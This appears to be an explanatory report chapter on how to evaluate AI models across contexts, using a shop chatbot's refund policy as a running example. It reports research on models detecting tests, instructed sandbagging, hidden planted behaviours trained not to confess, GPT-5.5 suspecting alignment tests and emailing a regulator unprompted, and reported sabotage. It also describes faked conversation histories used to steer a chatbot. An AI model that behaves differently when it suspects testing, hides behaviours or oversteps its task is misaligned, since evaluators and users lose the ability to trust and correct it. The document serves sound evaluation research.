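The extra consistency may come partly from models imitating their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history to show the model giving the neutral answer to every earlier question. All the models they examined had rarely chosen that answer before. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times in 120, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. A customer could do much the same to the shop's chatbot by pasting in an invented exchange where it agreed to a refund.

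*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, seems at first to contradict this. The study measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied across 250 runs. Conversation history made the answers more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and less variable in four larger ones.

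The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. In *CAPE*, history helped the smallest Llama model least. When researchers reworded the questions, which is the comparison closest to the other study's, history raised the two larger Llama models' agreement and slightly lowered the smallest one's. Model size may therefore explain much of the difference between the studies.

The evidence about large models is limited, however. Tosato and colleagues report a highly significant result for the four larger models, but their test can't produce one from only four pairs of numbers, so they must have treated individual questions as separate data points. Their result is therefore good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about others. In both studies, the conversation history also consisted of earlier questionnaire items, which are quite different from an argument with a customer.

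### Signs of being tested

Signs of being tested, such as a customer called Test User, matter more than most parts of the context because they can appear in every test but in no real conversation. If they change the model's behaviour, an evaluator could test a hundred contexts and get every rate wrong in the same direction.

Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to find out whether it can tell, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked instead at the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it questions about whether it was being evaluated, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a probe. The probe scores a new prompt by how closely the model's activations match the "yes" pattern.

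The researchers then took pairs of prompts, one from a test and one from real use. The activation probe gave the test prompt the higher score in about 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, 58% for prompt length alone, and 52% for a random direction in the activations. The 82% is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same data to pick the best of the model's 80 layers. But the activation probe also worked on several other sets of prompts, so the model seems to represent something that separates tests from real use.

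The activation probe may be detecting something broader than "this is a test". Prompts it classed as tests tended to be more structured, and real users' maths questions sometimes scored like benchmark questions, so the model might be representing whether a prompt looks like an exam. That would still be a problem for evaluators. The probe classed 94% of prompts from one set about deliberate underperformance as tests, and all of those from another about insider trading. The exception was a set of short, lifelike scenarios about lying, of which it classed only 37% as tests.

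None of this shows that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Nguyen and colleagues did run one experiment on behaviour, using 1,000 questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. The model normally answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when they instructed it to underperform. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. So mentioning deployment can strongly affect this model's performance when it has been told to underperform, but the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to.

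The researchers also tried to restore the accuracy by altering the model's activations directly. Pushing them along the activation probe's direction recovered less than 5%. Strengthening individual features recovered up to 25%, but strengthening one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. These results therefore don't establish that the researchers had found the part of the model that detects tests and switched it off.

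An evaluator could test whether a sign of testing changes behaviour by sending the same complaint about a sofa under the names Test User and Maria Lopez and comparing the rates of false promises. She should also compare Maria Lopez with another ordinary name, in case any change of name has an effect. If Test User gets fewer false promises, the sign changes behaviour, even if the model never mentions a test. If the rates are equal but an activation probe separates the two names, the model can detect the test but doesn't act on it, at least for refunds.

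A model could act differently in tests without intending to deceive anyone. The GPT-4.1 copies trained on classroom requests behaved well until a prompt resembled their training data. Similarly, a model whose safety training consisted mostly of exam-like prompts might learn to behave well mainly on such prompts. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that evaluators have reason to check whether a model behaves differently in tests, even if they find the idea of scheming models far-fetched.

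Nguyen and colleagues studied only one model, so their results can't show whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. They cite earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often worked out their exact purpose. By 2026, *EvalDetectBench* was describing test recognition as common among the most advanced models. These findings about detection don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 change their behaviour when they notice a test, which is what someone relying on a system card needs to know.

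### When a difference is a fault

A good model should behave differently in some contexts. A shop's chatbot, for example, should answer a Spanish-speaking customer in Spanish and be gentler with someone who is upset. Some of the differences that any study finds between contexts will also be due to chance. An evaluator has to rule out explanations such as these before reporting that a context makes a model worse.

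| Other explanation | Comparison that tests it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers vary from run to run | Repeat the same prompt in each context | Trhlik and colleagues, with 20 repeats |
| Any change of wording would have done the same | Reword the prompt without changing the context | Trhlik and colleagues, on one model |
| One training run turned out oddly | Train several copies with different random seeds | Dubiński and colleagues, usually with three to eight copies |
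| The new prompt would make any model misbehave | Give it to a model without the suspect training | Dubiński and colleagues, with untrained models and models trained on secure code |
| The right answer depends on the context | Use questions whose right answer stays the same | Trhlik and colleagues, for two of six traits |

Chance is the easiest of these to rule out, but the evaluator has to measure it for each model and setting. Tosato and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering made their answers vary more between runs, including for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In two of the other model families, reasoning also mostly increased the models' confidence in their individual answers, so confidence is a poor substitute for repeating the test.

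Chance can also mislead an evaluator who tries many contexts and reports the worst. If she runs 30 trials in each of 40 contexts and the true rate is 2% everywhere, at least one context will probably show 7% or more. She can check by running new trials in that context. If the high rate was due to chance, it will usually fall.

Repeats and control models can't show whether a difference is correct behaviour. A model that reliably writes more provocative opinions for Reddit than for a school essay may be doing what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The video script is especially hard to interpret because the model has to speak as the user and may choose the country a typical video-maker would choose.

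Their factual questions are better evidence of a fault, because a better guess about the audience can't justify a different answer. Japan's life expectancy is the same in a Reddit post as in a news article, but the models' choices on the two factual traits still differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, against 40% for matters of taste. The factual shifts were small, as the movement of 0.4 places suggests, so a user would rarely notice them.

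Bakman and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues mostly avoid the question of whether a model should have been consistent, because they judge each answer on its own merits. Telling an app to keep private data without permission is bad advice whatever came before it. Their results depend instead on whether the judge model scored the answers correctly. The evidence is weakest when the prompt openly asks for bad behaviour. One test used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and a model that complies with it is at least following instructions. For that reason, Dubiński and colleagues put more weight on the misaligned answers that followed innocent prompts, such as one asking the model to be truth-seeking.

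The personality questionnaires have no right answers, so they can't show whether a model does better with history or without it. To get an outside standard, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. With history, the models' scores came slightly closer to the human ratings. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average error fell from 6.67 to 6.42, compared with 8.21 for random answers. This is a modest reason to prefer testing with history when a model plays a character, but it offers hardly any support for doing so when a model does a task such as handling refunds.

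Refunds are easier to judge because the shop's policy is a fixed standard. On day 45, a promise of a refund is false regardless of the customer's language or mood, or the time of day. The chatbot's tone may reasonably change with any of these. An evaluator who scores only the promise, not the tone, can therefore count any difference that persists when she repeats the test as a fault.

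## How the adequacy of probes is judged

An evaluator can test the shop's chatbot in forty contexts and still learn little if her probes are poor. In one probe, the simulated customer might never ask for a refund. In another, the customer might mention the 30-day limit and so remind the chatbot of the right answer. The evaluator has to check each probe for such flaws, and then judge whether the whole set would have revealed the fault if the chatbot had it.

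### Creating the situation

An evaluator who only scores records of ordinary use can't judge how a model behaves in situations that never came up. If no customer wanted a refund, for example, the records can't show whether a chatbot follows the refund policy. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, measured this problem in a life-simulation game where AI characters live together as a family of five. They used 32 criteria for the characters' behaviour, such as whether a parent responds sensibly when a child wants to do something dangerous. Two AI judges could only read records of the family's daily life. A third played a member of the family and set up the situation that each criterion required.

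All three judges used the same model and scoring rules. The two that read records found enough evidence for a verdict in 56% and 54% of evaluations, compared with 92% for the one that took part. The gap was wider for conflicts and broken norms, at 19% and 22% compared with 100%, because the characters seldom insulted each other or broke promises unprompted.

The third judge also agreed with human labels more often (70%, against 33% and 40% for the other two), but this comparison overstates its advantage. Ryu and colleagues counted "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch when the human label was pass or fail, so a judge that declined to decide scored the same as one that decided wrongly. The third judge recognised only 87 of 144 failures. Since it left only about 23 of 288 evaluations undecided, it must have passed more than 30 cases that people had marked as failures.

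Ryu and colleagues count a substitute as creating the situation only if it preserves the trigger, the roles and the pressure of the decision. A similar theme isn't enough. For example, a customer who asks on day 45 how long the return period lasts is asking about refunds, but the chatbot can answer without having to disappoint anyone.

### Giving away the answer

An evaluator who sets up a situation can spoil the test by supplying the behaviour she wants to test. To prevent this, Ryu and colleagues added a probe gate, a separate call to a language model that checks each line before the judge speaks it. Suppose the criterion is whether a mother, Jiyeon, protects her son Minjun from danger. The gate should reject a line in which the judge warns Minjun about a kitchen knife, because the judge would be protecting him in Jiyeon's place. The judge should instead tell Jiyeon that Minjun is reaching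 for the knife. The gate also rejects quiz questions such as "what would you do?" when the judge could create a real situation. It explains each rejection, and the judge can try up to six times.

A similar gate for the shop would probably reject "I know your limit is 30 days, but could you refund me anyway?" But some real customers write like that, so the evaluator could keep the line as its own context and report its rate separately. She shouldn't mix it with messages that leave the chatbot to remember the policy.

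The gate mainly checks for help towards the right answer, but a probe can also push the model towards the wrong one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero once the researchers made the environment more realistic and nudged the agents less. Similarly, if the customer in a probe writes "just say yes, nobody will check", the chatbot's reply may be due more to that sentence than to the chatbot's own tendencies.

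Ryu and colleagues compared whole systems, so their results don't show how much the gate contributed. The gate is also a language model and may miss a hint that a person would notice. An evaluator should read a sample of the lines the gate accepts as well as those it rejects.

### Matching the probe to the claim

Two well-made probes of the same subject can give opposite results. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, give an example from research on gender bias. Asked to match names with occupations, language models consistently pair men's names with "surgeon" and women's with "nurse". But a model that scored résumés gave men and women the same score when their résumés were equally good.

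To make sense of such conflicts, Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework called EcoLevels, which sorts probes into three levels. Association probes test which ideas a model links together. Probes of task-dependent decisions set an artificial task with a clear outcome, such as deciding which of two students needs tutoring. Naturalistic probes imitate what users ask for, such as a cover letter. A probe has ecological validity if it resembles the task that the claim is about. Matching names with jobs can therefore be good evidence for a claim about stereotypes in the model but poor evidence for a claim about hiring, which needs a probe closer to hiring.

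An evaluator of the shop's chatbot could write a probe at each level:

- She asks it to complete the sentence "Customers who complain after 45 days usually get".
- She describes a day-45 case and asks whether the policy allows a refund, yes or no.
- She has a simulated customer plead for the refund over ten messages.

The chatbot could answer "no" to the second probe every time and still give in during the third. Averaging the two results would hide the most useful finding, that the chatbot knows the policy but doesn't always apply it. Morehouse and colleagues similarly treat conflicting results as clues about when a behaviour appears. They suggest that developers may have trained models to behave well on tasks such as scoring résumés without removing the underlying associations. They also predict that probes will agree more within a level than between levels. Both are hypotheses, and the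 group developed its framework only for social bias.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies a similar principle to tests of capabilities and safeguards. It focuses on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. To claim that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator needs to test it with the strongest setup that a capable user might plausibly build. To compare two models, she should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To claim that safeguards work, she needs to test them against the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

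OpenAI illustrates the first case with cyberattack tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score at 10 million tokens would have been accurate for that budget but would have understated what the model could do.

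OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in its own coding tool, Codex. The request is reasonable because users are likely to work that way, but OpenAI also has an interest in it, since it helps the company's models perform at their best. The guidance leaves open how to test propensities, which matter more to the shop owner.

### Resembling real use

A probe can pass all these checks and still look like a test. Because models can often recognise tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the conversations produced by Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, look more like real use. To measure success, they showed the model under test pairs of transcripts, each with one from Petri and one from a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the Petri transcript. If the model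 couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

Their main technique, critique refinement, had Petri draft four versions of each message. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticised every draft and Petri revised it. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use. They ran this on 149 test scenarios.

| Model under test | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
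|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but every model still picked out the test in at least 74% of pairs. The improvement may also be partly circular, because copies of the same model chose the most realistic messages and then judged how realistic the transcripts were. But some of it is probably real, because when other models did the scoring, the tested model also said less often that it suspected a test, though this drop was less clear for GPT-5.5.

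Part of the remaining gap could come from the tests' subjects, since Petri often stages dramatic events that are rare in ordinary conversations. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues started tests with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with the original session. They tried critique refinement and also ran the model inside the real coding software that customers use. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. A test that opens with a real user's message may therefore still be recognizable as a test within the next few messages.

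Greater realism also changed what some probes tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how closely each conversation kept to its intended subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mainly because its criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. Realism and purpose can conflict in the shop too. The most believable customer might accept the first refusal and leave, but that conversation wouldn't test how the chatbot handles pressure.

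The models' behaviour changed as well. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm in a test was explicit, but it went along with some of the same harm when the realistic version placed it inside routine work. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It looked safer in the realistic versions, which lacked the blunt provocations that had triggered those steps. An unrealistic probe can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

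Making tests realistic also uses budget that an evaluator could spend in other ways. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on much longer tests with several branches, they found more worrying behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Long tests are a good choice for finding out whether a fault can occur at all, while an evaluator who suspects that the model behaves better when it notices a test is better served by realistic ones.

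All of this rests on measurements that need more checking. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the judge that assessed suspicion with human labels on 65 transcripts, but they did not validate the judges that assessed realism, worrying behaviour or closeness to the subject. The model under test also helped write its own test and could in principle have steered it, though the researchers saw no sign of this. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power and employs one of the study's two senior authors.

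### Telling the behaviour from its neighbours

The evaluator also needs a criterion that separates a false promise from the replies most easily mistaken for one. "I'll ask my manager whether we can refund you" may be true and harmless, while "my manager will refund you" is a promise. She could write twenty such pairs, have two people and the judge model label each reply separately, and rewrite the criterion where they disagree.

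The rules in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* show how detailed a good criterion may have to be. A character that agrees to fetch coffee but never does so fails, because the criterion concerns actions rather than words. A vague reply such as "okay, tell me more" can't pass. If a character handles one situation well but fails seriously in another, the failure decides the verdict.

The last rule works for claims that something never happens, but not for claims about how often it happens. Over 300 random conversations, a chatbot that made false promises in 1% of them would nearly always get the same verdict as one that promised everyone a refund.

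Even with a careful criterion, it may be unclear who made the mistake. In the family game, the participating judge agreed with people on only 33% of the criteria about memory. The disagreements could have arisen because a character forgot an earlier event, the judge overlooked it, or the person labelling the case remembered it differently. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their judge matched human labels better when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored every quality in a single call.

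### How much of the declared ground the tests cover

A set of excellent probes can still leave out the most important question. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, propose a way to measure such gaps. Before testing, experts describe the setting where people will use the system. They then declare an operational envelope, the range of acceptable behaviour in that setting. They divide the envelope into broad requirements, and each requirement into criteria that someone can check against a single response with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". They weight each criterion by how much harm a bad response could do.

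An expert later looks at the evidence on a criterion and records an attestation, a signed-off judgement of pass, fail or cannot be determined. Coverage is then:

total weight of the criteria with an attestation / total weight of all applicable criteria

Suppose the evaluator of the shop's chatbot declares three criteria but tests only two.

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After day 30, no reply leads the customer to expect a refund | 5 | Not tested |
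| The chatbot gives the correct return period | 1 | Pass |
| The chatbot replies in the customer's language | 1 | Pass |

The chatbot passed every criterion she tested, so its pass rate is 100%. But coverage is only 2/7, or 29%, and the owner doesn't know whether the chatbot makes false promises. Hollek and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers together without merging them, because a single score would hide that gap.

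However, the weights affect only coverage, and each criterion counts equally in the pass rate. If the evaluator now tests the first criterion and the chatbot fails it, coverage rises to 100% and the pass rate falls to 67%. The pass rate would be the same if the chatbot had merely replied in the wrong language, so the owner needs to see which criterion it failed.

Coverage also includes criteria that the expert marked "cannot be determined", so an evaluation full of inconclusive results could reach 100% coverage. Ryu and colleagues use the same word for the share of evaluations that produced a pass or a fail, so the two figures aren't comparable. In a hypothetical example from Hollek and colleagues, a public health chatbot in a measles outbreak is tested with 62% coverage, and 7% of the tested criteria can't be determined. If those criteria had typical weights, excluding them would lower coverage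 to about 58%.

A bigger gap for anyone interested in contexts is that one probe can cover a criterion. A single polite message on day 45 would raise the shop's coverage from 29% to 100%, even though the evaluator had never tried an angry customer or one who claimed the staff had agreed. She can prevent this by writing the contexts into the criteria, with a separate criterion and weight for each kind of customer.

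Hollek and colleagues rely on two expert judgements to catch what coverage misses. To judge sufficiency, experts decide whether there is enough evidence for the verdict. In the paper's example, a user asks whether it is safe to take public transport during the outbreak, and the chatbot says it generally is, without asking whether the user is vaccinated. One such reply is enough to show a failure, but one good reply would rarely be enough to show that the chatbot always asks. To judge appropriateness, experts decide whether the criteria capture the right things for the problem, and whether the evidence contains anything important that the envelope left out.

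They don't turn either judgement into a number, and it's hard to see how they could without claiming more precision than they have. This leaves a lot to the expert. If the shop's chatbot makes 2 false promises in 100 conversations, somebody has to decide whether it has passed. The evaluator should set the limit for passing before she sees the result, and report the rate with its uncertainty, since another 100 conversations might produce none or five.

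Coverage is most useful for planning. With money for only 300 probes, Hollek and colleagues would give 200 of them to the criteria with the highest weights. Their measles example only illustrates the method, and they give no results showing whether evaluations planned this way find more faults.

### What nobody thought to declare

Coverage measures only the contexts that someone included in the envelope. If the shop's experts never thought of customers who claim that the staff have already agreed, the evaluator can reach 100% coverage and miss all of those customers. Similarly, nobody would have listed a fishing trip as a context for the model that researchers had trained on poisonous fish recipes.

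An evaluator's coverage can even fall when she comes to understand the risks better. If she has tested all three of the shop's criteria and then adds an untested fourth with a weight of 5, her coverage drops from 100% to 7/12, or 58%. A rival who never thought of the fourth criterion can still advertise 100%. Hollek and colleagues say that people can compare coverage only between evaluations with the same envelope. That is the right rule, but a customer choosing between two products may see only the percentages.

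Evaluators can look for omissions while they test. The judge in the family game noted odd behaviour that no criterion covered, such as a character that asked the same question after every action, and the designers used these notes to write new criteria. An evaluator of the shop's chatbot could similarly read some transcripts without a scoring sheet. She could also read complaints from customers, who will create situations that no expert imagined.

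### Testing the tests on planted faults

Evaluators can learn more about what their probes miss by trying them on a model with a deliberately planted fault. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The researchers knew the objective, so they could check the auditors' conclusions against it, but one model is too few to show which methods work in general.

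For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

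| What the agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and records of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a tool that wrote many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that gave the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

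The second row shows what a narrow set of scenarios can miss. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With the Petri records, the agent found models that deferred too much to users more often than with chat alone (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but found those with a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37, against 60). More information could also distract the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to interpret. An evaluator should therefore check the whole procedure, including whoever reads the results.

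Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. An evaluator who practises on the easier kind could badly overestimate her chance of finding a real fault. But a real fault may be easier to find if nobody has trained the model to hide it.

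Planted faults show that a model's answers about itself can be wrong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each on a different set of harmful material. They showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a badly behaved one, and asked which it resembled. Three versions nearly always chose the bad description, while the other three always chose the good one. The researchers also asked each of the three that chose the good description 350 other questions, ten times per question. At least one of the ten answers was harmful for 65% of the questions with one version, 92% with another and 97% with the third.

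As a test for harmful behaviour, the self-description missed half the models, including the one with the highest of these rates. Weckauff and colleagues also found that every version looked less harmful when they asked each question once instead of ten times, because asking once underestimates how many questions can produce a harmful answer.

### What a clean result is worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of faulty models it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models it wrongly flags. An evaluator needs both to work out how reassuring a clean result should be.

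If 100 of 1,000 chatbots have a serious fault and a test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, then 855 of the 900 sound chatbots get a clean result. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the test detects 80 of the faulty chatbots and misses 20, so 20 of the 875 clean results (2.3%) are wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.3, it misses 70, so 70 of the 925 clean results (7.6%) are wrong.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
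|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% |

With a sensitivity of 0.3, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7.6%. In the last row, the test flags faulty and sound chatbots equally often, so its result gives no information about whether a chatbot is faulty. The chance of a fault after a clean result also depends on the starting figure. If the shop owner put the chance at 50% before the test, a clean result would still leave it at 17% with a sensitivity of 0.8, and 42% with a sensitivity of 0.3.

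She can't use AuditBench's percentages directly in this calculation. Its agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and had ten guesses at what it was. It would presumably make ten guesses about a model without one too, so its success rate can't be used to work out a false-alarm rate. To measure that, an evaluator needs to test altered and unaltered models without knowing which are which.

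A developer could arrange this for the shop by training 20 copies of the chatbot to give in to insistent customers, in various ways, and mixing them with 20 ordinary copies. If the evaluator flagged 16 of the 20 altered copies, her estimated sensitivity would be 0.8 (95% confidence interval about 0.58 to 0.92). With the same starting probability of a fault and the same false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean result would then be between about 0.9% and 4.7%. An evaluator who can't retrain the model could instead write the fault into a copy's system prompt, though a fault added this way may be easier to find than one learned in training.

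Repeating the same test wouldn't make up for low sensitivity if none of the probes includes an insistent customer. Planted faults have a similar limit because someone has to think of them first. They can show that a set of probes misses a particular fault, but probes that catch every planted fault could still miss one that nobody thought of.

### Activation probes on new data

Activation probes, which read a model's internal state, could in principle catch a model that lies convincingly, but they too have to work on cases unlike their training examples. Apollo Research trained activation probes to separate honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B and reported scores between 0.96 and 0.999. The score is the chance that the activation probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

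A small follow-up used Apollo's three datasets, on role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance, to test activation probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on average when tested on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. Their average fell to 0.468 on the other two datasets, over 30 combinations, which is slightly worse than guessing.

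In the worst case, activation probes trained on role-playing scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on deliberate underperformance, which means they usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would have made them fairly accurate, but an evaluator would need labelled examples from the new set to know to do this. The probes may have learned something about format instead of deception, since the role-playing answers were free conversation and the others were multiple choice.

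These results show why a high score on familiar data isn't enough to show that a probe is adequate. An evaluator who relies on an activation probe should report its score for every pairing of training set and test set, including the pairs where it fails. The results don't show that Apollo's activation probes would fail on the larger model. They come from one person's informal test, and the five small models only read answers that the larger model had written.

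Activation probes may transfer better between related models than between kinds of data. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of one altered Qwen model and found that the classifiers worked well on the other altered models. They also found that each model represented harmful behaviour almost independently of its self-assessment. A probe that tracks whether a model regards itself as harmful could therefore reveal little about whether it is harmful.

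### What a report should disclose about its probes

A reader can't make any of these checks from a pass rate alone. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the group of governments also known as NAAIMES, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the context of use it represents, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI would add the budget and the checks for problems such as cheating, refusals and broken tasks. Combined with the methods above, this suggests that a report on the shop's chatbot should include:

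- the claim that the probes support, and whether it concerns what can happen, how often it happens or which model does better
- sample conversations, the full scoring criterion and how often the judge agreed with people
- how the evaluator rejected or rewrote probes, and how many
- any evidence on whether the model could tell the probes from real use
- the declared criteria, their weights, and which of them she did not test
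- the share of planted faults that the probes caught, and their false-alarm rate

The fourth item can change how readers interpret a reassuring result. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, so it didn't appear to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

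Evaluators also need to state the uncertainty in results from small tests. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better than the first.

Full disclosure can also ruin the probes. Developers may train the next model on published probes, deliberately or by accident, and it could then pass without behaving any better with customers. Publishing successful attacks would help people who want to misuse the model. The AAIMES Network therefore suggests keeping a large proportion of test items private and giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies or to the developer that has to fix the fault.

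For the shop's chatbot, the evaluator could publish the criterion, the list of contexts and a few conversations from each, and keep the rest private to test the next version. If that version does much better on the published conversations than on the private ones, it has probably learned to handle the published ones in particular.

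## Who should choose the contexts

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on five kinds of customer and measures failure rates that average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the rates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the five will average about 6.5%. The developer could publish that rate, describe the test accurately and leave out the other four.

A stake in the result can probably do more damage when choosing contexts than anywhere else in an evaluation. Outsiders can catch an invented figure by rerunning the test, and they can notice a generous scoring rule by reading the transcripts. But if the developer never mentions a context, outsiders have no test to rerun or transcripts to read for it.

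A rerun does catch some selective reporting. If the developer ran 100 conversations with each kind of customer and the true rate was 10% for all five, chance would produce a standard deviation of 3 points. The 6.5% would be luck, and a rerun would usually give a rate closer to 10%. But if the developer picked a kind of customer that really is easier, reruns would keep giving about 6.5%. An outsider would learn more by testing one of the other four kinds, chosen at random, where the rate would average about 10.9%.

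The developer could also promise to list its contexts before testing and to report the results from all of them. This would keep it from hiding bad results, but it could still list only easy contexts.

### Twelve scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, in two harnesses that managed the model's memory differently. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on games that ARC Prize hasn't published.

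| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

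OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score near the top and explains that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%. This matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score from another effort level. The difference between the two scores could be due to chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run.

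Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a good argument for its harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It wanted to know why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that the new settings better match real use because it also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool.

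ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the help its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results. The advice from NAAIMES leaves room for both positions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score all models' answers by the same criteria, but to decide whether to also hold the prompts and settings constant based on the purpose of the test.

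Neither position justifies the table in OpenAI's announcement, which puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol. TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI mentioned the changed settings in a footnote, but TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. The table also gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which TNW says cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built.

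OpenAI investigated because Sol's score looked too low, and it found a real problem. It would have had much less reason to investigate if the harness had inflated the score to 60%.

The shop owner should prefer the score from whichever harness works more like her own software. If her website sends the model only the customer's last few messages, a harness that sends the whole conversation could overstate how well the model will perform on her site.

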